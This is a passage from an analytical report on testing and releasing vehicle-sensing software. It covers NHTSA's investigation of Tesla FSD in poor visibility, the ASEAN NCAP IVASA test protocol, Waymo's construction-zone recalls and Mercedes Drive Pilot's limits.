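A test grid lists conditions and their severity down one side and types of object across the top. Each cell records the greatest distance at which the car reliably detects that object in that condition.

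The 12 figures that NHTSA asked Tesla for in July 2026 are a good starting point. They cover greatest detection distance, greatest classification distance and speed accuracy, each in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Where a condition varies in severity, NHTSA also asked for the fog density or visibility range behind each figure. If Tesla has never measured a figure, it must explain how and why it expects performance to differ from that in ideal conditions.

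The list includes speed accuracy because small errors in measuring a car's image can cause large errors in its estimated speed. A camera may estimate distance partly from an object's apparent size. If a car 75 metres ahead is 48 pixels wide in the image, a one-pixel error shifts its estimated distance by about 1.6 metres. If that error occurs in one of two measurements half a second apart, the estimated speed is off by about 3 metres per second, or 7 mph. If fog blurs the edges and the error grows to three pixels, the speed is off by 21 mph. Real software does better by averaging many frames, but fog still makes speed harder to estimate from camera images, whereas radar measures relative speed directly.

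The list has two gaps as a release gate. First, it leaves out rain and darkness, because NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers only conditions "that the vehicle cannot clear", and wipers and headlamps can usually deal with those two. A grid needs both, since wipers don't dry the road and headlamps have limited range. Second, the greatest detection distance could come from one lucky detection, so the grid should record the distance by which detection is stable in nearly every approach.

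A developer can turn each of those distances into a speed limit by solving the stopping formula for speed. The ranges in this table are invented. The speeds assume a half-second delay and, on wet roads, half the usual braking force.

| Condition | Reliable range for a pedestrian | Highest speed at which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, dry | 120 m | 84 mph |
| Unlit road at night, dry | 60 m | 57 mph |
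| Moderate rain by day | 90 m | 52 mph |
| Low sun ahead, dry | 35 m | 42 mph |
| Fog with 100 m visibility, wet | 45 m | 36 mph |
| Moderate rain at night | 40 m | 34 mph |

The car detects pedestrians from further away in daytime rain than on a dry night, but it has to drive more slowly because the road is wet. Rain at night is worse than either alone, so testing one condition at a time can miss the most dangerous combinations.

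The grid has 13 rows, one for clear air and three severities each for glare, fog, rain and darkness. With five types of object, that makes 65 cells. By the rule of three, showing that the car misses fewer than 1 in 100 objects takes about 300 faultless approaches per cell, or 19,500 in all. At five minutes each, those approaches would take about 1,600 hours on a track. Combining rain with darkness or testing a second speed would add to that.

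A sensible developer would start with the hardest test conditions. If the car fails in thick fog, the developer can exclude thick fog and find how thin the fog must be for the car to pass. If the car passes, milder conditions need fewer runs, but they still need some because a camera may change its exposure or the software may switch modes between mild and severe conditions. Simulated fog can reduce track time once the developer has checked it against real fog.

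### The IVASA protocol

IVASA, a new programme for testing driver assistance in Southeast Asia, gives exact settings for light and rain. It comes from ASEAN NCAP, a car-safety rating programme set up in 2011 by the Malaysian Institute of Road Safety Research (MIROS) and Global NCAP, a similar worldwide body. *Liangjiang enterprise aids ASEAN's first intelligent vehicle safety protocol* (2026), a notice from Liangjiang New Area, a district of Chongqing in China, reports that MIROS released IVASA on 28 July with the China Automotive Engineering Research Institute (CAERI). CAERI, a company based in the district, developed the core technology and equipment.

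IVASA produces ratings for car buyers and doesn't decide whether a carmaker may sell a feature. CAERI also offers Chinese carmakers testing for overseas markets, so it has a commercial interest in the protocol, though this doesn't show that the tests are lenient.

ASEAN NCAP's *Test Protocol for Basic Driving Assistance* sets these conditions:

| Test | Light | Weather and road |
|---|---|---|
| Day | At least 2,000 lux, unless the maker specifies a lower limit | Dry road, no adverse weather |
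| Night | Background of no more than 5 lux | Dry road, no adverse weather |
| Rain | At least 180 lux | 3.5 mm an hour, give or take 0.3 |

Fixed settings like these let two laboratories run nearly the same test. The targets also suit the region. Besides cars, trucks and pedestrians, they include a motorcycle carrying a child, a cow and a wild boar.

Two of the 25 scenarios are in rain and three are at night. In rain, the car approaches a stationary heavy truck at 60 km/h and a stationary motorcycle with a child at 50 and 80 km/h. The 80 km/h approach is demanding for the sensors because, with half the usual braking force, the car needs about 82 metres to stop. At night, a car and a motorcycle cut in ahead, and a pedestrian walks along the lane in the same direction as the car.

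The scenarios include no fog, and none combines rain with darkness. The protocol deliberately excludes glare by forbidding driving parallel to direct sunlight. This makes the results easier to repeat but leaves out one of the conditions in the Tesla investigation. *ASEAN NCAP launches IVASA programme to assess ADAS performance*, from Segmenty, lists tropical weather among the things the programme should cover, but a tropical downpour can easily be ten times as heavy as the test rain. The test car is also new, with no more than 5,000 km on it, its maker may calibrate the sensors beforehand, and its windscreen is cleaner than those of owners' cars.

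A car passes a scenario if it succeeds in two of up to three runs. If it fails each run with probability p, its chance of passing is

(1 − p)²(1 + 2p)

A car that hits the target in 30% of runs would pass 78% of the time. This may be acceptable for comparing new cars, but it is far too lenient for deciding whether to release a feature. A developer who borrowed the settings for that purpose would need to run each test many more times.

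### Degradation detection and the time a warning needs

A grid of test conditions shows where the car's sensing fails. Degradation detection is supposed to keep the feature from driving on in those conditions. When visibility drops, the system has to recognise the change and alert the driver, who then has to take over. The car travels further during each of these steps.

Suppose a car at 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, drives into a cloud of dust with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead.

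| Time | Event | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Dust blinds the cameras | 150 m |
| 1 s | The system recognises the loss of visibility | 121 m |
| 1.5 s | It alerts the driver | 106 m |
| 4 s | The driver brakes hard | 34 m |

The car needs 60 metres to stop once the driver brakes, so it hits the stopped vehicle at about 43 mph. Two and a half seconds is not an especially slow response for a driver relying on the car. The example even assumes that the driver brakes hard at the alert, before seeing anything in the dust.

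If the driver takes r seconds to respond, the latest warning that prevents a crash comes this long before impact, measured at the car's original speed:

r + v/(2a) = 2.5 + 29/14 ≈ 4.6 seconds

With a warning three seconds before impact, the car still hits at about 57 mph. With less than two and a half seconds' warning, the driver doesn't brake before impact. If the driver needs five seconds to react because they have to put down a phone and work out what is happening, the warning has to come about seven seconds ahead, when the car is more than 200 metres away.

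The car can start braking before the driver does. If it slows gently, at 3 metres per second squared, as soon as it detects the dust, it is down to 20 metres per second when the driver brakes, and it stops about 19 metres short. This would probably help more than a louder alert, although slowing in dust also exposes the car to traffic behind that can't see it.

NHTSA's letter to Tesla breaks the process down in much the same way. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view once it appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver and to determine whether to stay engaged, and how long it waits between an alert and disengaging. It also asks whether the car brakes or steers as it hands over control. A release gate needs to set limits on those intervals, and the limits have to depend on speed.

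Sensitive detection systems can raise too many false alarms. Suppose visibility is bad in 1 minute of every 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the clear ones. Fewer than one alert in ten is then genuine, and drivers will soon stop taking the alerts seriously. Any test of degradation detection has to count false alarms in ordinary driving as well as failures to detect fog on a test track.

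The most important cells in the grid are those where the car senses badly and doesn't recognise it. A developer should list these cells before release, and test both gradual changes, such as thickening fog, and sudden ones, such as leaving a tunnel into low sun. No system can recognise a dust cloud before it is detectable, so the car's speed has to leave some margin for sudden changes.

### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

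Federal regulators are now investigating how well Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) detects when its sensing is degraded. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of both the Beta and Supervised versions, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four Teslas had crashed with FSD engaged after entering an area with sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone.

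On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) extends the case to 3,203,754 vehicles, including newer models, and lists nine crashes, still with one death and one other injury. NHTSA is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

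In the first stage, in 2024, NHTSA described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. The defect alleged in the second stage, in 2026, is the narrower one that the system fails to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. A Level 2 feature may be unable to drive in fog and still be acceptable if it recognises the fog and warns the driver in time.

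In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD didn't recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. According to NHTSA's closing document for the first stage (2026), FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path" in each of these additional crashes.

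A warning just before impact helps very little, as the timeline shows. In its July letter, NHTSA writes that the drivers may have been unaware of the conditions, or unaware that they were responsible for intervening.

Tesla began to develop an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it wouldn't necessarily have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

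In another update in 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. Tesla may have had a defensible reason, such as too many false alarms, but a driver who is looking at a phone won't notice a silent yellow message.

### Cameras without radar

Tesla developed its degradation detection system when it began replacing radar with a camera-only approach, called Tesla Vision, in mid-2021. Electrek reports that Tesla's engineers tried to talk chief executive Elon Musk out of removing radar because rain or sun could blind the cameras.

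Musk argued that ordinary radar adds more noise than information. In messages to Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, he wrote that the "probability of safety will be higher with pure vision than vision+radar". He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed, which Lambert disputed.

The argument against radar has some merit in clear air, because radar also picks up bridges. But it is weakest in fog and glare, when the camera captures less information and even a coarse radar echo is valuable. NHTSA hasn't found that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

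During the first stage of the case, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA writes that the document appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has demanded the related emails, test records and safety assessments. The document's contents are not public. Lambert thinks it "almost certainly" shows that radar catches things cameras miss, but he infers this from the title. It could equally describe a few incidents with an old radar, or an argument that Tesla later tested and rejected.

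### "Direct photon count"

On Tesla's earnings call in April 2025, an analyst asked Musk how a camera-only car would deal with sun glare, fog and dust. "Actually it does not blind the camera," Musk replied, according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*. He said Tesla uses "direct photon count". A processor normally turns a camera chip's light measurements into a picture for people to look at, a step that can wash out bright areas. Tesla's software skips that step and uses the measurements directly.

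Using a camera's raw measurements is a plausible way to get more detail in glare and darkness, because processing the picture can lose some of it. But it can't recover detail from a pixel that has received more light than it can measure, or remove sunlight that a dirty windscreen has scattered across the image. Fog reduces contrast before the light reaches the camera. Musk claimed only that the car sees in fog as well as people do, "probably better", and he didn't address dust.

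NHTSA rightly asks Tesla which cars and software versions have the feature, whether each car that crashed had it, and whether it would have improved detection. Musk said the breakthrough happened "some time ago". If the cars that crashed already had the feature, it wasn't enough to prevent the crashes. If they didn't, it might help, but somebody would have to show this with tests.

In July 2025, Tesla gave NHTSA a presentation on the subject that included data from low-visibility situations. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked material secret because competitors could use it. That may be true, but the secrecy leaves outsiders with no way to check Musk's answer.

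On the same call, Musk complained that the car's insistence on attention reduces the value of FSD, and said that Tesla would "gradually lighten up on that". Drivers who pay less attention need earlier warnings, so relaxing the monitoring makes it more important to detect when sensing degrades.

### Where the case stands

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline for all or part of eight answers to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). These include answers about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, driver alerts and the crashes. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case by early December.

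The evidence that FSD was engaged in these crashes and that visibility was poor comes from crash reports, Tesla's responses and, in some cases, the press. NHTSA interprets the data so far as showing that alerts came late or not at all, and calls this a concern. A safety defect is still an allegation, and the agency could still close the case, as it did with the one on phantom braking.

Nobody can yet say how often FSD crashes in bad visibility compared with human drivers. NHTSA thinks the count of nine crashes among 3.2 million cars may be too low, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently. The letter asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode but not for a breakdown by weather, so even complete answers wouldn't provide the mileage needed to calculate FSD's crash rate in fog.

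### All conditions, or only those the car has passed

Tesla's advertising is the best argument for withholding FSD until it is shown to be reliable in every kind of weather. NHTSA asks Tesla to justify Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which he wrote in reply to a post saying that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla also wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Since Tesla sells the feature for use in all weather, it has little reason to object if a regulator asks for test results that cover all weather.

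As a general rule, it is too strict to withhold a feature until its sensing is reliable in all conditions. In thick enough fog, neither a car nor a person can see far enough ahead to drive safely at 65 mph. A realistic rule would require the car to slow to a speed its sensors can support, or stop driving. Keeping the feature off on clear days wouldn't make it safer in fog, and would take away any benefit it has in good weather.

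Limiting a feature to conditions in which it has passed testing works well when the car can predict the bad ones. It can predict darkness from the time of day. It can also calculate the sun's position from the time and its own heading, so it could refuse to drive towards a sun less than 15 degrees above the horizon without having to recognise glare. Near the equator, this would make the feature unavailable to cars heading towards the sun for about an hour after sunrise and an hour before sunset. In a northern winter, it could be unavailable to them for most of the day, which would give the developer a strong incentive to improve the cameras.

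Rain is a little harder, but wipers and rain sensors help. Snow can both hide lane markings and lengthen the stopping distance. Fog patches and dust are the hardest because they can appear within seconds on a clear road. A forecast can rule out some days and places, but it can't predict every patch.

The weak form therefore needs a second test for fog and dust, to check whether the car recognises that it can't handle the conditions while it or its driver still has time to respond. A feature that fails this test should stay off on roads where those conditions are common, or run slowly enough that a late warning still leaves time to respond.

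NHTSA's account of the crashes suggests that FSD failed the second test on at least some roads. That supports restricting it in glare, fog and dust until Tesla publishes timings for its warnings, and lowering speeds where those conditions tend to appear suddenly. It is a weak reason to switch FSD off in clear, dry daylight, where the case for restricting it has to rest on other evidence, such as how closely drivers using it watch the road.

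## How manufacturers stage their own releases

US law did not require Tesla to show that FSD could recognise fog before customers used it, so the only requirements for release were Tesla's own. Waymo and Mercedes-Benz have set themselves quite different requirements.

| | Tesla FSD | Waymo's driverless taxis | Mercedes Drive Pilot (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for the next step | In 2021, seven days of good driving by the owner | A finding that the change creates no unreasonable risk | Approval for a higher speed or a new market |
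| Who decides | Tesla | Waymo, and in California also the state | Mercedes and the authorities |
| What leads to a step back | Ignored reminders (for one driver) or a recall | Incidents on the road or a regulator's order | Rain, darkness or too high a speed (for one trip) |
| Main test | Driver behaviour | Driving performance and crashes | Operating conditions |

### Tesla tests the driver

Tesla's test lasted seven days, and an average US driver covers about 250 miles in that time. If a driver goes that far without a lapse, the rule of three shows with 95% confidence only that they average fewer than one lapse every 83 miles. Owners also took the test before they had the feature, so it measured how well they drove rather than how well they would watch a car drive itself.

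The test probably kept out some reckless drivers, and it let Tesla expand gradually, which limits the harm from a fault that every car shares. But it could not provide any evidence about sensing, because every owner who passed received software that missed the same things.

Tesla has long argued that data from customers' cars improves the system. When a driver takes over, the car can record the preceding camera footage, which engineers can use to correct the software. This is an advantage over a small test fleet. But takeovers are a poor measure of whether the software is ready for the next step, because they also depend on how closely drivers watch.

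Suppose the software makes a mistake every 50 miles, and drivers take over to correct 90% of the mistakes in their first month but only 60% in their third. Takeovers fall from 18 to 12 per 1,000 miles, although the software makes as many mistakes as before. Most of the uncorrected mistakes end harmlessly, so crashes might not reveal the problem for a long time. A company that relied on takeovers would conclude that the car needed less supervision, when in fact drivers had become less attentive. Reviewing a random sample of trips, including those without a takeover, would avoid this error.

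Tesla handles the limits of its sensing largely through warnings. *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, a page of the Model S owner's manual, covers simpler features than FSD, such as adaptive cruise control and automatic parking. It warns that these features may not work as intended in heavy rain or snow, on poorly lit roads at night, or when direct sunlight interferes with the cameras. If something blocks or blinds a camera, the car displays a message and may disable the features. Otherwise the driver has to decide whether conditions are good enough to use them.

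One warning is that above 50 mph, the cruise control may not brake if the car ahead moves aside and reveals a stationary vehicle. This is almost exactly what happened in both Ford crashes. Suppose a Tesla at 65 mph is two seconds behind a car that swerves 20 metres before the obstacle. The Tesla has 78 metres left, just enough to stop if it brakes within half a second. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to realise that it isn't braking has already travelled 72 of those metres. The warning is accurate, but to act on it a driver has to brake without waiting to see whether the car will.

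The manual describes the cruise control as a comfort and convenience feature and tells drivers never to depend on it to slow the car enough. Tesla makes much larger claims for FSD, so a similar disclaimer would be much less convincing.

In 2025 Tesla seemed to reverse its approach to driver behaviour. Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to the company about a function that recommended FSD to drivers presumed to be drowsy. Topka was concerned that the function promoted FSD to people who might be unable to supervise it, encouraged them to rely on it too much, and implied that FSD was more than a Level 2 system. Topka also cited a public statement from August 2025 that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention", and asked whether Tesla still stood by its instruction to keep hands on the wheel.

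The car would do better to tell a drowsy driver to stop and rest than to recommend FSD. The function has some merit, since the driver is already on the road and software that keeps the car in its lane may well be safer than a person drifting out of it. But the driver then has less to do, which makes falling asleep more likely, and nobody is ready when the software misses something. In 2021 Tesla at least tried to select careful drivers, whereas this function recommended FSD to some of the people least able to supervise it.

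### How Waymo decides that a step is safe

Waymo's taxis have no driver to warn or select, so the company has to judge the system itself. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company evaluates major changes, which include new software, wider operating conditions and the removal of the trained operator. Waymo approves a change when it decides that the system is ready and creates no unreasonable risk. Otherwise, it delays the change while engineers deal with the critical problems.

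Waymo's experts weigh the results of many methods together when deciding whether to approve a change because, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), no single method is sufficient for evaluating automated vehicles. This is reasonable, since a simulation can be unrealistic and a million miles on the road can miss rare events. But it gives the experts a lot of discretion, and an outsider can't easily tell whether they would have approved the same change with worse results.

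One of the methods, described in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), does have acceptance criteria. Waymo assembles dangerous scenarios for the operating conditions in question, runs the new software through them in simulation, and compares the measured collisions and serious injuries with the criteria. The benchmark is a model of an unimpaired human whose eyes are on the hazard, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

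This is much closer to a proper release gate than Tesla's seven-day test, because it tests the software in the conditions where it will run. But it tests sensing only indirectly. For example, a car that drives between traffic cones into a closed lane without hitting anything would add nothing to a count of collisions.

Waymo expands in stages, by place and type of road. It starts with closed-course trials, then tests in phases on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Passengers in California could take freeway trips from November 2025, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). A year later, Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

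Waymo also restricts driving by weather and can impose new restrictions within a day. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. That day Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later its Safety Board decided on a recall. Better sensing would not have helped, because the car had detected the water but wrongly decided to continue.

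### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo's best evidence is its crash record. Sataua reported that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. The pedestrian figure partly addresses the worry that a feature might shift the danger to people outside the car.

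The comparison is between crashes per mile and an estimated rate for "statistically comparable" humans. For the comparison to be fair, the estimate has to match the places and kinds of road, because people crash more often per mile in city traffic than on an empty highway. It also has to allow for crashes that human drivers never report, although this matters less for injuries than for minor damage.

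A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about 208 reported injuries over 270 million miles, and 82% fewer would be about 37. The record provides much weaker evidence about deaths. Human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance at the national rate, so even a record of no deaths would only just suggest that Waymo's cars were no worse.

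An independent IIHS comparison covering about 50 million miles supports the same conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans. But Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that data on driverless cars is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

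Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so older miles may not reflect how the current system performs. Reimer also noted that remote staff help the cars when they have problems. The record therefore reflects both the cars and their human support, and it might get worse if the fleet grew faster than that support.

An overall figure can also hide a problem on one type of road. Suppose 5% of the miles were on freeways, where human drivers have a third as many injury crashes per mile as on city streets. If Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes than humans on city streets but twice as many on freeways, they would still have 79% fewer overall.

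### Construction zones and the freeway pause

The freeway incidents show how hard it is to decide when to restart. In April 2026 Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th. On the 20th, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began to review the events, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

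On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June the Safety Board decided on a recall. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, and Sataua say the service returned in late July, so the first month of driving was presumably without ordinary passengers.

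The fix did not prevent eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three cars entered a coned-off lane a few days later, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Rivers dates this to 9 November, but Sataua dates what seems to be the same incident to 5 November. If Sataua's date is right, the incident happened before the update and is a less telling failure.

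Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to get past a "traffic break" in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used its power over driverless permits to bar Waymo from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV called Waymo's repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" and will keep the restriction until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, though it continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

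On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no final fix at the end of the month. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of them, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for this second problem on 6 November.

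The table gives the likely source of each fault. The school-bus entry comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

| Incident | What the cars did | Perception or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | Stopped or began to stop, then set off while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out | Probably judgement, since they had responded to the bus |
| Flood, April 2026 | Detected the water and drove on slowly | Judgement |
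| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Did not recognise closure signs | Perception, at least in part |
| Bay Area cones, May 2026 | Failed to recognise the zone, gave priority to other hazards, or both | Waymo names both without saying how often each occurred |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Failed to recognise and avoid closed lanes | Both, in unknown proportions |
| Traffic break, November 2026 | Tried to pass the patrol cars | Not known |
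| Officer directing traffic | Responded wrongly after losing sight of the officer | Not known, but it resembles a tracking failure |

When an officer is hidden from view, a car can keep a record of where the officer was standing and what the last signal was. Tests for temporal consistency should therefore include people and signals that disappear from view for a few seconds, as well as objects that the detector loses track of for no obvious reason.

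A strict sensing standard would have caught some of these faults, probably including the missed signs in Phoenix, but not the flood. None of the closed-lane entries appear in Waymo's crash record, because none caused a collision. Waymo has emphasised the lack of collisions in its defence. That is relevant, but people work in those lanes on foot, and a company shouldn't wait for a collision to count the entries as failures.

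Before restarting, Waymo should show how many closures its cars pass correctly. Suppose the fleet met 200 freeway closures a night in October, an invented figure. Eight entries in 37 days would then be one for every 925 closures. By the rule of three, if the cars passed 3,000 closures without an error, Waymo could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1 in 1,000, which is barely better than the rate that led to the ban. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, Waymo would need 300,000 closures without an error, or about four years of driving at 200 a night.

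Waymo can run many of these tests much faster by replaying recorded closures in simulation, with the cones and signs moved around. It could then use the supervised tests on real freeways to check that the simulation is realistic. It should also test on closures that its engineers did not study when they wrote the fix. The school-bus recall is a reason for caution, because Claims Journal reported that most of the violations NHTSA is now examining happened after Waymo had installed the remedy.

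California's freeway ban applies the weak form of the claim fairly well. The state barred the cars from the roads where they had repeatedly failed but let the city service continue, which Waymo says provides more than half a million rides a week. If Waymo's cars turn out to be much safer than human drivers on freeways despite these incidents, the ban will lead to some deaths that the cars would have prevented. Only a crash rate for freeways alone could show whether they are that much safer.

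### Mercedes and the price of strict limits

Mercedes restricted the conditions in which drivers could use Drive Pilot, its Level 3 feature, from the start. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* says the feature reached the United States in late 2023. A Particle.news summary, *Mercedes Pauses Drive Pilot Level 3, Drops ‘Eyes‑Off’ From Upcoming S‑Class Refresh*, reports that drivers could switch it on only on limited stretches of highway in California and Nevada, and not in rain or at night.

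Mercedes told Carscoops that the top speed was 95 km/h in Germany but remained 60 km/h in the United States, pending further approval. Speed limits like these greatly reduce what the sensors have to do. With half a second's delay and the gentle braking that UN Regulation No. 157 assumes, a car needs 36 metres to stop from 60 km/h, 83 metres from 95 km/h and almost 150 metres from 130 km/h.

In a notice to dealers, Mercedes-Benz USA (2025) also announced a software update that made Drive Pilot available in more situations, including certain construction zones. Such an update can loosen an in-car check that the software carries out, so it should have to pass the release gate again.

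Mercedes no longer offers Drive Pilot on the updated S-Class, its flagship saloon. EVMagz expected the electric EQS to lose it too. Company spokesperson Tobias Mueller said the benefit to customers was narrow and the development costs were high, according to Particle.news. Heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* adds that too few buyers wanted a system with so many restrictions. None of this suggests that Drive Pilot was unsafe. Mercedes representatives told WardsAuto that engineers are now working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), which would need about four times the sensing range of the US version.

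For now, Mercedes is selling a driver-assistance system it calls "Level 2++", which it can offer in far more places because the driver remains responsible. This makes the commercial incentive rather perverse, since a company that takes responsibility for the driving has to prove its sensing in each set of conditions, while one that leaves it with the customer can release a feature almost everywhere with weaker sensing. Regulators would strengthen this incentive if they set a sensing standard only for Levels 3 and above. They should probably set one for Level 2 as well, or at least demand good monitoring of the driver.

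### What outsiders can check

Mercedes's limits are the easiest to verify, because anyone who has a car with Drive Pilot can try to switch it on in the rain. But this only shows whether the limit works, not how often the sensors miss something on a dry day at 60 km/h.

Waymo's recall reports are unusually informative. They give the dates and numbers of incidents, the committees that met and the changes that followed, so an outsider can see that the same kind of failure returned after a fix. They omit the test results Waymo relied on when it decided to restart. Outsiders also need the company's mileage data to recalculate crash rates from reported crashes.

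Tesla's warnings are public, but they can't show how often the cameras miss a stationary car, and the company has asked NHTSA to keep its low-visibility data confidential. None of the three companies appears to publish a failure rate for perception alone, the figure Mobileye wants regulators to use.

Companies could disclose much more without giving away their software. Waymo could publish how many freeway closures its cars encountered each month and how many they entered, and Tesla could publish takeovers and missed hazards from a random sample of trips. An independent laboratory could audit both, using recordings that neither company helped choose.

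## Oversight after release: the United States

California could quickly bar Waymo from its freeways because driverless cars need a state permit there. Tesla needs no permit to sell FSD, and neither company needs federal approval for its driving software. If a feature's sensing is poor, the federal government usually finds out from crashes and complaints.

### From self-certification to recall

US carmakers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), none of which yet obliges them to meet a requirement for sensing. So when a company adds a Level 2 feature by software update, it has nothing to certify about the feature's sensing, and it can send the update to every customer as soon as it thinks the feature is ready. After that, federal oversight usually works like this:

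1. Companies report certain crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order. The order covers crashes in which a Level 2 feature or an automated driving system was on at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. Owners can also complain directly.
2. If NHTSA notices a worrying pattern, it opens a preliminary evaluation and sends the company questions.
3. It then closes the case or upgrades it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed investigation.
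4. After that, it closes the case or presses for a recall. If the company refuses, NHTSA can order one, and the company can fight the order in court.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of the robotaxi developer Avride on 6 May 2026, after reading the company's crash reports and watching footage of several incidents. According to the law firm Covington's overview, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), the crashes involved changing lanes, responding to other vehicles, or responding to stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

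To order a recall, NHTSA has to show that a car either fails a federal standard or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in normal operation can establish a defect, and that normal operation includes foreseeable abuse by owners. This should help NHTSA with Level 2 features, since driver distraction is foreseeable. But without a sensing standard, the agency has to argue in each case how many missed objects are too many, and its evidence comes mostly from past crashes.

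### How long an investigation takes

| Case | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected braking in Teslas | February 2022 | Closed in June 2026, no action required | 4 years 4 months |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | Upgraded in March 2026, apparently still open in early December | 17 months to the upgrade |
| Tesla's Smart Summon | January 2025 | Closed in April 2026 after software updates | 15 months |
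| Waymo on flooded roads | Incident on 20 April 2026 | Waymo decided on a recall on 24 April | 4 days |

The first three cases are NHTSA investigations. In the last case, the company acted on its own, which is much faster than an investigation when a company accepts that it has a problem.

Customers can normally keep using a feature while NHTSA investigates it. The agency's poor-visibility investigation covered about 800,000 more Teslas in its second stage than at the start. An investigation that takes years may therefore end with many more affected cars on the road than when it began.

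NHTSA's investigations take time partly because the agency has to wait for answers. It sent Tesla questions about Smart Summon on 16 January 2025 and received the final response on 25 April. Tesla asked to keep parts of that response confidential. NHTSA also has fewer people to read the answers. Its workforce fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026).

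### Smart Summon, the best case for fixing things later

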